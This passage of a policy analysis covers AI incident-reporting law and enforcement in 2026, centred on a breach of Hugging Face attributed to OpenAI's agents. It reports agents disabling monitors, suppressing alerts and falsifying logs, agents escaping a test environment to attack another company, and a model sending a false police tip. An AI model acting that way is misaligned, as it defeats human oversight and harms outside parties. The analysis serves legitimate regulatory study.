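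During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office says that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

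The complaint also cites an OpenAI report from early October. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company had discovered that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. This behavior is much closer to SB 53's deception category than a break-in at another company is. Whether OpenAI filed an incident report about it is confidential.

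The state wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement separately. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices.

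Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side must hand over evidence during discovery. Myrow notes that a settlement before trial could prevent this.

### Other American inquiries

Fifteen other state attorneys general had written to OpenAI on 3 August. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), they asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show it could run them responsibly. They also said OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The letter isn't a court order, but destroying records after receiving it would put the company in a much worse position in any later lawsuit.

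At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused to children and other users. Those cases concern a released product and are mostly unrelated to incident reporting.

A senior official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over potential dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The commission has announced no findings, and Myrow warns that its investigations can take years.

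### The European Commission's requests

The European Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, about three weeks after gaining them. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the models after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and missing summaries of training content.

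Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission titled these first requests "Simple request for information", which raises some doubt about how binding they are. Mondaq describes such requests to general-purpose model providers as legally binding and says that ignoring one can lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that didn't answer would get a second request before it risked a fine.

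After OpenAI and Anthropic answered its first questions about safety, the Commission sent them more on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the two companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but the office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

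Her answer is the clearest public evidence so far that developers file incident reports under the AI Act. She didn't say which incidents they reported or whether they met the deadlines. If the Commission first heard about an incident from a journalist, the developer may have hidden it, may not have found it yet, or may have thought that reporting it wasn't required.

The companies could still argue that the Act doesn't cover models in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts take this view. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face breach. This reading would cover the most serious incidents, but a developer would have no duties for a model until losing control of it, which would be too late for the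 risk assessment that the Act is supposed to require.

| Authority | Action in 2026 | Legal basis | Result by the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general | Letter to OpenAI, August | Consumer-protection and data-privacy laws | No public result |
| California's attorney general | Investigation and subpoena, September; lawsuit, November | Unfair competition law and public nuisance | No ruling |
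| Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry into several AI developers, confirmed in September | Consumer protection | No public findings |
| European Commission | Information requests, August and November | AI Act | Answers to the first safety questions under review; no announced fine |

### Evasion, avoidance or unproven

The public record contains no proven case of evasion, meaning an illegal failure to disclose, but it shows several ways in which companies have disclosed less than their critics wanted.

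| Route | Main example | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling outside a definition | OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach | Unproven as avoidance; no duty to report, on the state's reading | Cal OES said the breach didn't meet the threshold, and nothing shows that OpenAI arranged its conduct to stay below it |
| Reading commitments narrowly | GPT-5.3-Codex | Unproven | OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous; no authority has ruled |
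| Publishing late | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | Neither; no statute applied | Release and publication dates |
| Publishing late | EU summaries of training content | Unproven; possible evasion | The Commission's requests to more than 30 companies |
| Publishing little | OpenAI's and Google's AB 2013 summaries | Unproven | Both are brief, but the law asks only for a high-level summary |
| Revising quietly | Safety frameworks | Mostly avoidance; possible evasion by xAI | Zhu's comparison of successive versions |
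| Going to court | xAI and AB 2013 | Attempted avoidance | An open legal challenge, unsuccessful so far |
| Withholding answers from investigators | OpenAI and California | Unproven | The state's allegation, which OpenAI denies |

The missing European summaries may be the easiest violations to prove, because anyone can see that a document is absent. The Commission would still have to show that the provider had released a new model since August 2025. A provider could claim that its latest version is only an update to an older model, and older models don't need a summary until August 2027.

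Quiet revision is usually lawful, but xAI may be an exception, because Zhu found no published account of any of its revisions. xAI broke the law if it made a material change after 1 January 2026 without giving reasons and was a large frontier developer at the time. The attorney general could check this with the dated versions and xAI's revenue figures.

### What regulators could verify

Regulators can already check whether a document exists, when a company published it and whether it covers the required subjects. California's attorney general can also subpoena the unredacted version and internal messages about what a clause meant.

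Checking whether a company has reported all its incidents is much harder. California and the Commission have both asked OpenAI for more information about its incidents, which suggests that neither can count them independently. An investigator would need the company's agent logs and enough computing power and expertise to search them. A full search could be very expensive, as OpenAI's own was. Regulators could instead examine a random sample. If serious incidents occurred in one test run in 23,500, the rate Anthropic found for break-ins, regulators would need to check about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

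The Commission has the stronger powers. It can demand access to a model for its own evaluation, order corrective measures and restrict a model's sale, and it is building secure environments to test the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These tests could show whether a released model is as safe as its developer claims, but not what an earlier version did on the developer's servers or how much compute the developer used for training.

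The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on general-purpose models. Those companies can complain about violations of the rules for such models, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies may be the first to notice that a model doesn't match its documentation, though they know little about its training.

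California has fewer ways to check compliance. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to inspect a developer's systems or test its models. The attorney general can investigate, and in 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It is unclear how many he has hired.

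*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Cal OES, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

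## Proposals to widen the duty to report

By 1 December 2026, none of the year's American proposals to make AI developers report more incidents had become law. The Hugging Face breach is a convenient way to compare them, because California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold.

### Changes to California's law

In August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI described these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face breach.

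OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor could shorten the longest delay in most of the 2026 cases, which was the time developers took to notice what their agents had done. But developers wouldn't have to tell the state what they found unless California also changed its definition of a critical safety incident.

On 18 September, Governor Newsom directed state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released their recommendations on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that they would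 cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

A law like this would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, but that depends on the definition legislators write. Neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters mentions making the reports public.

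The shorter deadline would matter less than the wider definition. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. If that had been a reportable incident, Anthropic would have had to report it to the state by day 87 under a 15-day deadline, or by day 74 under a 48-hour deadline.

Auditors might find some incidents sooner. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed auditors would assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. But a staff member at METR told a state senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The recommendations therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

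The recommendations aren't binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, may have to decide whether to sign them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national duty to report. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. The bill uses nearly the same four categories of critical safety incident as the state laws, but theft of a model's weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.

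OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach as a loss of control. The bill's definitions don't explain that term, but the agents left a closed test environment and attacked another company without instructions to do either. The bill excludes some evaluations from its deception category but not from its loss-of-control category.

The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). State attorneys general could opt in to receive some reports by secure transmission, which suggests the public wouldn't see them.

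PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, puts the maximum civil penalty for most violations at $1 million a day. A developer that hid an incident for 30 days could therefore owe $30 million. In California it would owe at most $1 million if a court counted the concealment as one violation.

The bill would treat a company as a large developer if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would include a well-funded start-up with few sales, which SB 53's $500 million revenue test would miss. But the under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds, including the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and could not lower them. If better methods let developers train equally dangerous models with half that compute, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

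Trahan has since started to rework the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan published a summary on 19 November and promised the full text later.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

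Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful AI systems, and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them. The reports would be exempt from federal and state public-records laws.

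The bill defines an incident broadly in most respects. The definition includes an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. The coding agent that switched off its monitor and falsified its logs would qualify if it ran on a covered system, without anyone having to show that it increased catastrophic risk.

But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that the bill would probably not cover an event identical to the Hugging Face breach, which the sponsors cited as a reason for the bill.

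One counterargument is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and OpenAI's agents had left theirs by the time they attacked Hugging Face. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say that the test continued until the company stopped the agents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the further difficulty that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI hadn't released one of the two models involved. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale.

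Some exclusion for tests makes sense, because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests and the government would learn little from a report each time they succeeded. If the exclusion ended once an agent affected systems outside the test, developers would not have to file most of those reports but would still have to report the breach.

### Other drafts and bills

Moran had already introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in June. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents including a model trying to evade human oversight, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The requirement would probably have covered the breach. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

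Moran's bill would also cover evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as signs that a model could on its own speed up the development of more powerful AI. A developer might therefore have to report a test result even if nothing had gone wrong. PYMNTS, a business news site, cites a Reuters report that Moran thought a bill devoted to reporting was more likely to pass than a broad one.

On 24 September, two Democratic and two Republican senators announced a transparency bill. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). It is unclear whether those requirements would cover individual incidents.

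Anthropic has drafted a bill and shared it with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes an early, private draft under which developers would report "major safety incidents" to the Commerce Department. The draft's definition of that phrase would determine whether the Hugging Face breach counts. Outside evaluators would also have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, so the government wouldn't depend entirely on the developer for a warning.

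The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, another House bill, would let federal evaluators ask developers how much of their AI research proceeds without human review. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, participation would remain voluntary, so the bill wouldn't create a duty to report incidents.

### Federal guidance and the White House's demand

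In mid-October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents.

Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. The breach fits this definition well. The coding agent case also does, because an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

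An attack by an agent acting on an attacker's instructions isn't primarily a control incident, though it could still be a cybersecurity incident. This would have been the case if a hacker had planted text on a web page telling OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example might be an agent trying to switch off its monitor but lacking permission. The agencies provide channels for sharing incidents and near misses, and ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause.

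California might be able to give the guidance some legal effect, because SB 53 lets Cal OES accept equivalent federal guidance in place of its own reporting rules. Cal OES would first have to decide whether voluntary guidance can count as equivalent.

The White House has used stronger language. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials.

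This demand doesn't appear to have legal force. Hoefer mentions no statute behind it, and a task force can't create a legal duty on its own. Companies may still find the demand hard to ignore. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for every customer until the department lifted the controls.

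### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Would it have required a report of the breach? | To whom | Would the public have seen the report? | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request to amend SB 53 | No, unless the definition of an incident also changed | Nobody, under the request itself | No | A company's request |
| California's recommendations | Probably | Cal OES | Probably not | Not binding; bills possible from 7 December |
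| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Probably, as a loss of control | Commerce Department; possibly state attorneys general | Probably not | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, reworked | Probably | Probably the Commerce Department | Unclear | Summary published; no bill text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, because of the testing exclusion | Homeland Security, for incidents it covers | No | In committee |
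| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, as an attempt to evade oversight | Commerce Department | Probably not | Introduced in June; not enacted |
| Senators' transparency bill | Unclear | Unclear; the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it | Unclear | Announced in September; not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft | Unclear | Commerce Department | Unclear | Private draft |
| Federal guidance | No, though the breach fits its definition | NIST, NSA and CISA, voluntarily | Unclear | Published in October |
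| White House task force's demand | Yes, but apparently without legal force | Federal officials | Unclear | Reporting process announced in October |

None of these proposals clearly provides for the public to read individual incident reports.

### What researchers recommend

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, would base the duty to report on what the government needs to learn. Companies would report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or exposed a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach meets all three descriptions. Since a company might dispute whether an event was unexpected, an agency would need the power to issue more specific rules. It could also stop requiring reports of a type of event once experts understood it well.

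Arnold and Llerena disagree with California's advisers about how quickly companies should report. They think a more relaxed timetable may be acceptable for events like the Hugging Face breach, so that engineers can deal with the problem first. Where a full report would get in the way, they suggest a simple notice first and the details later. A 48-hour deadline seems reasonable for such a notice, because other organizations may still be exposed. It would be too short for a reliable account of why an agent acted as it did, as Anthropic's later correction of its July report showed.

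GovAI, a research organization, recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer's summary of its *Improving frontier AI incident reporting regimes*. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering companies that disclose near misses some protection from liability, or credit with regulators for good faith. It also suggests supporting independent incident databases so that researchers could check companies' reports against them.

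The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 gives more weight to the danger of moving too early. Ziosi and the other contributors warn that hasty rules may entrench policies that don't work, but that delay leaves people exposed to serious harm. Incident reports can make this choice easier by supplying evidence, but California still has to decide how to sort urgent reports from routine ones.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats the proper scope of mandatory reporting as an unsettled research question. It also cautions that collecting reports doesn't reduce risk unless somebody analyzes them.

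### Would agencies receive too many reports?

Industry groups objected to SB 53 even in its narrow form. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said developers would have to spend time and resources on "hypothetical risks" at the expense of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That objection is weaker for break-ins now that several have happened, but it still has some force against a duty to report capabilities that haven't harmed anyone.

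A wider definition would probably not overwhelm a competent agency if it covered only actual losses of control. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported more than 80 of these in testing. If five developers each reported 80 in a year, the agency would receive 400 reports, fewer than NASA's aviation reporting system received every two days in 2023. But AI reports may take much longer to analyze, and Cal OES doesn't have NASA's decades of experience.

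Near misses could be far more numerous. Suppose a developer's agents complete 100 million runs in a year and try to get around a restriction in one of every 1,000. Reporting each attempt separately would produce 100,000 filings from that company alone. An agency could instead ask for regular totals, the number of runs examined and a detailed account of the most serious or unusual cases. Arnold and Llerena likewise favor periodic reporting for much of this information, and would let companies anonymize and aggregate some of it.

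### Security flaws and self-incrimination

A report filed quickly may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, so a detailed report within 48 hours could have shown anyone who stole it how to exploit the same flaw. Every agency that holds a copy is another possible target. The first notice could leave out the technical method and give only the time, the systems affected and whether the danger continues. The agency could then collect the details securely once the flaw had been fixed, or when it needed them to protect others.

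Legal exposure is harder to deal with, because a candid report can become evidence against the company. In the United States, employees have a constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, but companies do not. Employees who fear prosecution may be reluctant to write a frank account.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government consider a company's voluntary disclosure of a violation when setting a civil penalty. Disclosure would help the company with regulators, but it wouldn't stop a victim from suing.

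Lawmakers could go further and bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, while still letting them obtain the underlying logs and messages. The Federal Aviation Administration treats pilots' confidential reports in a similar way. Complete immunity would be harder to justify, because Hugging Face and other victims may have losses to recover.

### One national rule or a national minimum

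A federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws. Obernolte and the other sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Only three states so far have incident laws for frontier developers. They share one definition of an incident, and filing three short reports takes little work. The burden would grow if the definitions diverged. Under California's recommendations, a developer might have to report a breach to California within 48 hours, then work out whether the same event met a narrower definition in New York.

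As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from creating "new substantive obligations" for developers on incident reporting, outside audits or risk disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that this is narrower than the blanket pre-emption in an earlier draft. States would keep their authority over consumer protection, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, so lawsuits like California's against OpenAI could probably continue. But California couldn't widen incident reporting as planned.

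This version would still have produced more reporting on the Hugging Face breach than the state laws, because its definition is broader. But if a new kind of incident later fell outside the federal definition, states couldn't add it and would have to wait for the federal government to act. Federal priorities can also change quickly, as they did when President Trump revoked Biden's notice rule for training runs on his first day in office. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but an administration could still enforce it weakly.

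Trahan's reworked version would set a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in place. Lieu also wants a minimum and has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on incident reporting.

A federal minimum gives companies less certainty, because the strictest large state could in effect set the rule for the whole country. The federal government has the better claim to lead on national security, where Arnold and Llerena think states often lack the expertise and resources. But it could receive and analyze every report without preventing states from asking for more. A shared reporting form would remove much of the duplication, and a company could send the same first notice to every authority entitled to it.

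Congress has little time to settle the dispute this year. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January. Democrats will then control both houses, but they won't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto on their own.
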